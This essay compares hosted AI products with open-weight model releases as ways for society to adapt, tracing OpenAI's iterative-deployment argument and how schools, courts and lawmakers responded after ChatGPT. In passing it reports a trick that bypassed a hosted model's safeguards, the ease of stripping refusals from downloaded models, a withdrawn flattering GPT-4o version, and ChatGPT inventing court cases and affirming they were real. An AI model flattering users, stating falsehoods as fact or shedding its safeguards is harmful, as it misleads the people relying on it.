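# Hosted AI Products and Open Weights as Ways for Society to Adapt to AI

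## What are the two routes, and what does it mean for society to adapt?

Companies that train large AI models let other people use them in two ways. A company can keep a model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Firms that take the first route, notably OpenAI, argue that it gives schools, courts, employers and governments time to adjust, because the public meets each more capable model in turn. They call this iterative deployment. The second route gives similar technology to people whom no provider supervises. This may help society adjust, but it may also create more changes for society to adjust to, and quite possibly it does both.

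### Who holds the weights

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network's output is good enough, and the final values are called the weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, so it matters a great deal who has them.

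A product contains more than weights. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one whose user sees the text that goes in and the text that comes out, but not the procedure in between, which may involve several models and further steps before and after them. Someone who has the weights can run the model directly and read the probability it assigns to every possible next fragment of text.

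Many customers use hosted models only through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. A shop's customer-service chatbot often works this way. Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a spectrum, and four of its levels matter most here.

| Level of access | What the user can do | Who can change or withdraw the model | Example |
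|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | Use the model through one application | The provider | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Send requests from other software | The provider | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on chosen examples | The provider, though the customer shapes its own version | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, modify and copy the model | Whoever holds the copy | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

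From the first row to the third, the user gains freedom and the provider gives up little. Even a customer's fine-tuned version stays on the provider's machines. The provider passes control to the user only in the last row.

A few developers also publish their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, which is why the term "open-weight" is used instead. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that licences also set different conditions on adapting and redistributing a model. Llama 3.1, for example, comes under Meta's own licence, and DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence. These differences matter to a hospital's lawyers but not to a fraudster, who will ignore the licence.

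The provider of a hosted model can cut off all its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had deployed one of these models to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 came back worldwide at the start of July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

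Nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. A government can forbid its use, and sites such as Hugging Face, where most people go to download models, can take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think that removal hinders many casual misusers. But a determined person can find a copy that somebody else stored or uploaded again. Flaws are also harder to fix. A host can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it.

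One model can be available at several levels at once. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma, an open-weight model, from its AI Studio website after Gemma generated a false claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn, but kept it available to developers through an API (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). Google controlled access through both the website and the API, but it could not withdraw copies that other people had already downloaded.

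People draw different conclusions from this permanence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes releasing the weights of weaker models but not of the most capable ones, because a developer who publishes weights gives up every means of stepping in later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, also describes this loss as permanent, but lists as a benefit that no provider can change or retire a model that a user has come to depend on.

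### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It contrasts adaptation with measures that change the capability itself or who has access to it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or offering it only through an API. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between building flood defences and cutting emissions.

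Society can't rely on controlling the models, partly because training keeps getting cheaper, which increases the number of developers to supervise. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail, and weights get out by accident, as when Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

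The framework traces how an AI system comes to cause damage. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation addresses the last three stages. For example, a criminal might use a model to write spear-phishing emails to a firm's staff, each tailored to its reader and apparently from a supplier or the boss.

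The firm can try to avoid the attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and the state can help by prosecuting enough fraudsters to deter others. Defence deals with the emails that are sent anyway. Spam filters catch some of them, training teaches staff to doubt the rest, and requiring a colleague's approval for sensitive files limits what one careless click can give away. Remedy reduces the harm from attacks that succeed. Insurance or a compensation scheme can cover some of the loss, and Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that a company keep some false documents on its servers, presumably so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

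None of these measures changes the model. They work about equally well whether the email came from a hosted chatbot, a downloaded model or a person, so a good deal of adaptation does not depend on weights. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claims about their merits, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures of this kind are effective against risks from AI. The encouraging precedents come from other fields. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the 2024 paper's authors, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept rising. It credits seat belts, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving, among other things. The decline began only after people had been driving for most of a century.

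Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation holds the spread of a capability fixed, so publishing weights, which changes that spread, does not count as adaptation. It changes what society has to adapt to. It may also change how well society can adapt, if the people who build spam filters or train bank staff can use the weights to do things they could not do before. The first effect can make adapting harder while the second makes it easier, so an argument that counts only one is incomplete. Bernardi and colleagues mostly argue that a society that can cope with misuse can safely publish more. The claim that openness also helps society cope needs separate evidence.

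Bernardi and colleagues also define adaptation more narrowly than most people would. In everyday usage, a school that finds a better way to teach with a chatbot has adapted. Bernardi and colleagues accept that wider meaning but focus on harm.

### From exposure to changed practice

People who argue that a product has prepared society for AI often confuse four things: exposure, awareness, the ability to respond, and a change in behaviour. In the phishing example, the firm's accounts clerk is exposed when she tries a chatbot at home. Awareness comes when she or her manager realises that the same chatbot could write a faultless letter in a supplier's name. To respond, the firm needs somebody with the authority to rewrite the payment rules, and perhaps money for a better mail filter. The firm remains about as easy to rob as before until behaviour changes. That happens when a supplier writes with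 new bank details and the clerk telephones to check before she changes them, because the rule now requires it.

The steps need not come in this order. An email provider can improve its filter and protect clerks who have never heard of the problem. But adaptation often stalls, and Bernardi and colleagues give some reasons. They describe it as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. Carrying out the response can fail even where some people understand the danger well, because that understanding has not reached everyone who must act, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries do not coordinate. With smoking, for example, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and measures to reduce it.

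Exposure is by far the easiest of the four to count. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but that figure doesn't measure what those people now do differently. Even professional software developers may try a model without coming to rely on it. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models were 12 percentage points less likely to be used in a working product. Mozilla attributes this gap to the tools for deploying open models rather than to the models' abilities.

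### Hosted products, with and without weights

Hosted products such as ChatGPT already exist, and they will not disappear because someone else publishes weights. The relevant comparison is therefore between a world with only hosted products and a world with both hosted products and open weights. The difference between the two, good or bad, is the marginal contribution of open weights. Arguments about weights tend instead to treat open and closed as mutually exclusive.

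Bengio and colleagues call the harmful half of this marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. In the phishing case, a hosted chatbot may refuse to write the scam, or its provider may notice a customer asking for thousands of such emails and close the account. With a downloaded model, no provider is watching and the refusals are easy to remove. How much this adds to the risk depends on how often the hosted safeguards actually stop anyone. The benefits should be measured the same way. A bank could train a downloaded model on the scam emails its customers report without sending their mail to an outside company, but this counts in favor of open weights only to the extent that a hosted model, under a suitable contract, would not have done the job.

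Anthropic also used marginal reasoning to defend a hosted model, Fable 5, in June. A trick for bypassing the model's safeguards had let it find software flaws, but Anthropic argued that these were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick.

Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in judging each release by the risk it adds to that of existing models. Each release becomes part of the baseline, which makes the next one look harmless by comparison. If, hypothetically, ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 5%, no single one would look alarming, but the risk would end up 63% higher. The risk a release adds also depends on the adaptation buffer, which is the time between the release of a hosted model and the release of open weights with the same ability. Society could be better prepared for weights that come out a year after the hosted model than for weights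 that come out the same week.

The two routes overlap a great deal. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a firm that has downloaded it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied AI Ping, a service that passes requests on to competing hosts, in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts it listed, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Hosts offering a model under the same name differed in speed, in how they returned errors and in how much text the model would accept at once. Sometimes the developer is also a host. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, gives away the weights of its Qwen3-32B model and also charges customers to fine-tune and run it on Alibaba's machines.

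This rented use has grown fast. On OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many models, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026). On a similar gateway run by the software company Vercel, their share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. These figures don't represent the whole market, because developers who use such gateways want a choice of models, and people who use ChatGPT directly aren't counted.

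A firm that rents a DeepSeek model in this way has the API level of access shown in the table. Its host can monitor, limit or cut off its use. However, the firm can switch to another host, and no single company can withdraw the model from all of them. The firm can switch only because the weights are public, so this option belongs on the list of things that open weights add, along with any savings from competition between hosts. Those savings count as adaptation only when the firm spends them on protection it could not otherwise have afforded.

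## Why is releasing AI as a hosted product said to give society time?

OpenAI first made this argument in 2019, before the products it is now used to defend existed. It was discussing GPT-2, a language model whose weights it eventually published in full. OpenAI began to say that institutions and the economy would adjust to each new hosted model only after it had launched ChatGPT.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

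OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new. OpenAI withheld its weights because it feared people would use them to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing emails, and published a much smaller model instead. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

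In May OpenAI replaced this refusal with a release schedule, which it called staged release. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The 124-million version was already out. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. OpenAI said it staged the release to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and see the effects of each stage. Outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime.

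OpenAI learned more about GPT-2's risks between stages of its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, according to *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Other partners showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

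The staged release of GPT-2 gave society nine months at most, and the delay depended on other groups choosing not to release similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model about five times as large, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and two of the teams working on such models had explicitly copied the staged approach. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its schedule mainly to give the field a worked example of a staged release.

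A later attempt gave society much less time. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### From weights to products

OpenAI chose differently for GPT-3, a much more capable model, which it offered in June 2020 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights, whereas an API could also reach small ones. And an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, because it would review each application before launch and cut off customers who used the model for things like spam or harassment. OpenAI also hoped to learn from its partners what goes wrong in real use, but giving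 society time to adjust was not among its three reasons.

The ChatGPT launch in November 2022 was similar. OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in its iterative deployment, but the stated aim was to collect users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

Society became central to OpenAI's argument in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, try the technology themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It named both its API and open-sourcing models as ways to promote use. In April, *Our approach to AI safety* added that first-hand experience had drawn people into the debate more effectively than anything they could have been told.

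The clearest statement about weights is OpenAI's March 2024 response to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, which had asked for comments on models with public weights. OpenAI (2024) said it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment, including helping society adjust, "across both product releases and weight releases".

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described two ways AGI might arrive. It might come at a single moment, in which case people can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. Or it might come through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, and attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the first.

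Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 decision and later headed OpenAI's policy research, disputed this. He said the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, in line with its current philosophy, and that none of its caution was based on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The posts from 2019 support his claim that the release was incremental, although OpenAI did not announce the schedule until May.

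The earlier documents mostly defended releasing models step by step, but in the newest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

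### What the argument assumes

The case for iterative deployment has four premises: laboratory tests cannot predict how people will use a model, people adjust to what they have experienced, releasing AI in small steps leaves time between releases, and the provider can correct its mistakes.

There is good evidence that laboratory tests miss things. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed the useful applications it expected, such as writing assistants and translation, but not programming. Within six months, developers had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed lines of code. More recently, OpenAI found that limited use of a new model inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed, and it paused access until it had better safeguards. This episode supports trying a model out on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents it as support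 for iterative deployment, but the users were inside OpenAI, so it does not show that a developer has to launch a public product to learn.

Some lessons can be learned only when many people use an AI system. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI recalled being "shocked" by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and by the uses they found for it. A downloadable model can also attract many users, as the code-completion tool suggests, but its publisher learns only what people choose to reveal. A host can study its customers' requests. This helps the host correct mistakes, but it helps everyone else only if the host publishes what it has seen.

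The second premise, that people adjust to what they have experienced, is plausible but incomplete. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built systems such as seatbelts around it. But people had long experience with cars before road deaths began to fall, so a lack of experience can hardly explain the delay. OpenAI also acknowledges a "capability overhang": AI can already do much more than most people and businesses are getting out of it. Evidence is needed to show whether schools, courts and lawmakers have adjusted to ChatGPT, but in its statements OpenAI mostly asserts that experience helps.

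Society can also sometimes adjust to a model before its release, without the public having to try it. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested that a developer whose model posed severe risks might warn the operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it widely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. It also pointed out that some protections against AI-assisted biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't involve AI.

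The third premise is complicated by a tradeoff between small steps and long pauses. If models improve at a steady rate, a company that halves the size of each step has to release twice as often. Early release can, however, bring the first warning forward. Suppose a troublesome ability will arrive in three years. Banks and schools have three years to prepare if the public can use weaker versions from today, but none if the developer keeps everything secret until the end. The time gained is the interval between the first useful warning and the arrival of the ability, and people can get that warning from a weaker model whether they download it or use it on a website.

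So the first three premises support gradual release by either route, as OpenAI's 2024 comment implies. Only the fourth favours hosting.

A company that publishes a model's weights can still correct course in one way, by not publishing more models. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the third GPT-2 model might change its plan to publish the fourth. A company that hosts its models can also correct or withdraw one that is already in use. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi concludes that a company can responsibly release hosted models much more aggressively than open ones, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

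The host's control over the product is a real advantage, but it covers only some mistakes. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT tomorrow, students would still know that a machine can write their essays, and rival companies would still offer chatbots. The advantage also ends, at least partly, once someone publishes weights with similar abilities. OpenAI predicted this in its 2024 comment, writing that capabilities only a few developers had then would eventually spread widely. The host's control therefore protects society mainly during the adaptation buffer, and its lasting value depends on what people do with that time.

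### The commercial motive

OpenAI earns money from the kind of release it says is good for society, so critics suspect the argument is an excuse. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like "marketing". The history partly supports him. In 2020 OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for this kind of release, and it fully described the benefits to society only once it had a popular product to defend.

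However, OpenAI argued in 2019 for giving people time, before it had any product and while it planned to give the model away, so it can't have invented the idea to sell subscriptions. It also never hid the commercial reason for the API. Publishing weights has commercial motives too, and OpenAI mentions brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers. Any doubt about arguments from companies with a commercial interest therefore applies to Meta and DeepSeek as well.

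A better test is whether the company slows down when doing so is against its interests. Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, and in June 2026 it planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the US government's request (SiliconANGLE, *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO*, 2026). But the first delay gave OpenAI time to work on its model, and the second happened because the government wanted to review new models before their wide release. In neither case did OpenAI wait because schools or employers had not caught up, which would be the best evidence that it releases gradually for their sake.

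Brundage's complaint is subtler than Marcus's and, I think, harder to answer. He worried that the 2025 statement set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A company can sincerely believe in iterative deployment and still drift toward that standard, because every release that causes no disaster makes the next warning sound alarmist.

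### Speeding up competitors

Rivals also learn from a product launch what is possible and what customers want. thezvi describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in AI use, interest and spending. If that spending brings more powerful models sooner, early release takes away some of the time it was supposed to give society to adapt.

Both effects can be measured in months. Suppose ChatGPT made people take AI seriously twelve months earlier than they otherwise would have, and the resulting competition brought later models forward by eight months. Society would then have gained four months to adapt. If competition had brought those models forward by fourteen months, society would have lost two. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

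Defenders reply that someone else would have started the race anyway. A forum post, *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, argues that rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever an equivalent system appeared. A later start might even have been worse, since companies would have had more computing power and better techniques ready to use, and progress could then have been more abrupt. The post leaves open whether an earlier or later start is more dangerous, which seems right to me. The reply does weaken the charge against the launch of ChatGPT in particular, because the underlying technology was not new. OpenAI had finished training the models behind it in early 2022 and had been selling access to their predecessors since 2020.

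The argument is less convincing as a defence of launching every later model as soon as it is ready. thezvi also worries that a company that releases quickly encourages others to do the same. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, by contrast, Altman calls iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard.

OpenAI has accepted since 2023 that releasing hosted products could speed up AI development and leave society less time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to change its plans for continuous deployment. This risk does not make open weights the safer choice, because publishing them can increase the same competition and also gives rivals a working model to build on.

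### The size and frequency of the steps

Gradual release helps only if experience with one model prepares people for the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, but he doubted that OpenAI's changes would always be so small. thezvi lists several past releases that felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He worries most about future jumps, when existing safety measures might stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

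ChatGPT shows that a small technical advance can have a large effect on the public. Its model closely resembled one OpenAI already had, but people could use it for free through a chat window. Measuring the model's abilities would not have predicted how much ChatGPT changed.

Frequent small steps create a different problem because institutions cannot study each one before the next arrives. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's three-month intervals left enough time for a credibility survey, but not for a study of how a year of using a chatbot affects a class of fifteen-year-olds.

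Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objects to gradual rollouts altogether. He told Nolan that they may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them, and called this "reckless experimenting on the public". Altman accepts part of the premise, arguing in October 2026 that the benefits of AI justify putting up with some misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). His position is reasonable for harms from which people can recover, but much weaker for a harm so large that they could not recover from its first occurrence, because they would have no later chance to apply what they learned.

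In such cases, OpenAI said in 2025 that it may stop short of a wide release and limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed without releasing the model itself. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. A company that hosts its models can follow this plan much more easily than one that publishes their weights.

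It is hard to decide when such a period has begun. On the day OpenAI called for limits, its rival Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would in future wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The postponement was mainly to give engineers time to improve the model's security and alignment, and it gives the public time only as a side effect. Altman's proposal goes a little further by letting the limits rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, which would make the pace of AI depend partly on whether people were keeping up.

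## Have institutions adjusted because of ChatGPT and similar products?

The case for iterative deployment assumes that people adjust to what they have experienced. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about whether they do. Schools, courts and lawmakers reacted, some within weeks. Most of the changes that reached daily practice took two to four years, and the main protections for vulnerable users came only after people had died.

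| Area | Early response | Months after ChatGPT's launch (approx.) | Later measure | Months after ChatGPT's launch (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | New York City blocks ChatGPT | 1 | The city announces AI classes for all its high school students | 45 |
| Courts | A Texas judge makes lawyers certify that they have checked AI-written text | 6 | The American Bar Association explains lawyers' duties when they use AI | 20 |
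| EU legislation | The European Parliament votes for duties on model developers | 6 | The duties begin to apply | 32 |
| State chatbot laws | New York State passes a law on companion chatbots | 29 | The law takes effect | 35 |
| Mental health | OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o | 29 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | 34 |

### Schools

In January 2023, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, mainly because it feared cheating and wrong answers. Students with phones could still use it. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block, which he attributed to "knee-jerk fear", and promised to give teachers examples of good use.

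*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, a survey by the research organisation RAND, found that 18% of American teachers used AI in their teaching in autumn 2023. Only 5% of districts had a policy on students' use of AI, and another 31% were writing one, according to *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, CSBA's summary of the same research for California's school boards. When RAND asked principals, 18% said that their school or district had given any guidance on AI. The figure was 25% in the schools with the least poverty and 13% in those with the most.

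Teacher training spread next, and just as unevenly. Education Week (2025) reported that about 67% of low-poverty districts had introduced AI training for teachers, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. If districts kept to their plans, nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers by that autumn, compared with six in ten high-poverty districts. There is a similar gap among students. Diliberti (2026) found in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* that richer parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more.

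By 2026 schools had done more, but they still lagged behind the spread of AI. Four in five students used AI for schoolwork, yet about half of schools had no AI policy and only 6% of teachers called their school's policy clear, according to an article on Stanford University's annual AI Index (Constantin, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, 2026). A survey by the teachers' group Educators for Excellence found that 43% of teachers had received no AI training, and fewer than a quarter thought their training adequate for helping students use AI (Rubin, *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*, 2026). Training levels were little better than in the 2024–25 school year, when about half of teachers had received some training or information (GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026).

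Educators are more confident than one would expect from these figures. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey commissioned by IBM, found that 83% of educators felt prepared to teach AI literacy, but only 16% of parents thought that schools were adapting well. Some teachers have no doubt taught themselves, which is a form of adaptation, but a school cannot easily check what they have learned.

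It is harder to say how many teachers use AI. The survey that GovTech described found that 85% did in 2024–25, while a Gallup poll reported in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) found 59% the following year. The two surveys probably defined use differently, since *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use held steady over the past year. If use did hold steady, it levelled off while many schools still had no policy.

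State governments have mostly offered advice. By December 2025, 35 states and territories had official AI guidance for schools, none of it binding, according to *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, from the National Association of State Boards of Education. In most schools, individual teachers still decide how to handle AI.

In September 2026 New York City changed course again. It barred students through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from using generative AI at school for a year, and it barred companion chatbots for every grade. The Associated Press reported in *NYC, U.S. largest school system, bans AI for students through 8th grade* (2026) that high school students will have AI literacy classes twice a year, and that some will try a few AI tools under a teacher's supervision. The moratorium covers more than half a million students, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised to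 study the technology's effects during the year, ABC News reported in *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026). Los Angeles restricted AI for students of all ages, and a committee is meeting through the school year to recommend a policy.

This second ban is better designed than the first because it sets aside time to investigate and leaves older students a supervised way to learn. But nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the country's largest school system still thought it needed a year to work out what to do. Parents haven't settled the question either. In a September poll by the National Parents Union, an advocacy network, 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively, and 71% supported banning students from using chatbots throughout the school day.

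Exposure clearly caused all this activity, and schools acted without waiting for proof of harm. It is less certain that their work will stay useful. A teacher who spent 2023 redesigning essay questions faced a different problem in late 2025, when AI browsers could complete an online quiz unaided. Supervised writing in class addresses both problems, whether the student's model is hosted or downloaded.

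### Courts

In March 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and believed it when it said yes. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions. In June Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he based the fine on an existing rule that makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

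This is close to the ideal case for iterative deployment. A weak model caused a small, public and recoverable harm, newspapers around the world reported it, and every lawyer could learn from it without making the same mistake. Judges reacted quickly. Before Castel had ruled, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule that November but dropped it in June 2024 after lawyers objected. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published an opinion on how lawyers' ordinary duties, such as competence and confidentiality, apply to AI.

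Lawyers kept filing invented citations despite a famous warning. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 500 by November 2025 and passed 1,000 during 2026. Charlotin said in 2025 that new cases had risen from about two a week before that spring to two or three a day. The total can't show whether lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and opponents and judges now look for the problem. Many of the cases also involve people without a lawyer, whom professional guidance doesn't reach.

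In June 2025 the High Court in England dealt with two cases together, in one of which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp wrote in the judgment that guidance about AI was insufficient on its own, and she asked the leaders of the profession and of law firms to take practical steps. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a senator that people in their own chambers had used AI to draft rulings containing serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings.

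Better products have helped less than their sellers promised. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested research tools that the leading legal publishers had built to answer from real documents. The tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer models may well do better, but a lower error rate can make people check answers less.

A lawyer needs to check that a cited case exists and supports the argument whichever model they used, including an open-weight model run in the firm's own office. This takes a few minutes per citation. Courts had the right rule before ChatGPT existed and learned to enforce it through exposure to such products, but getting several hundred thousand busy people to follow it is taking much longer.

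### Legislation

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems by use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example. This approach works poorly for a model that can do thousands of different tasks.

EU officials were already considering general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. The member states' joint position on the AI Act, adopted six days after ChatGPT's launch but drafted over the preceding months, covered "general purpose AI systems". ChatGPT made the subject urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect their own AI companies, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

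Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It exempts developers of open-source models from much of the documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

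These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Before the duties took effect, OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Much of its improvement came from extra computing while it answers, which a threshold based on training does not measure well. Legislators had anticipated this kind of change and let the Commission adjust the threshold. The law is therefore still useful, but Europe took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to apply these duties, even though a draft of the law already existed.

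A regulator with existing powers can move much faster. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with better privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model.

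American state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, developed differently. These products reached a large public before ChatGPT did. Replika appeared in 2017 and Character.AI opened in September 2022, but for years lawmakers paid little attention. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October.

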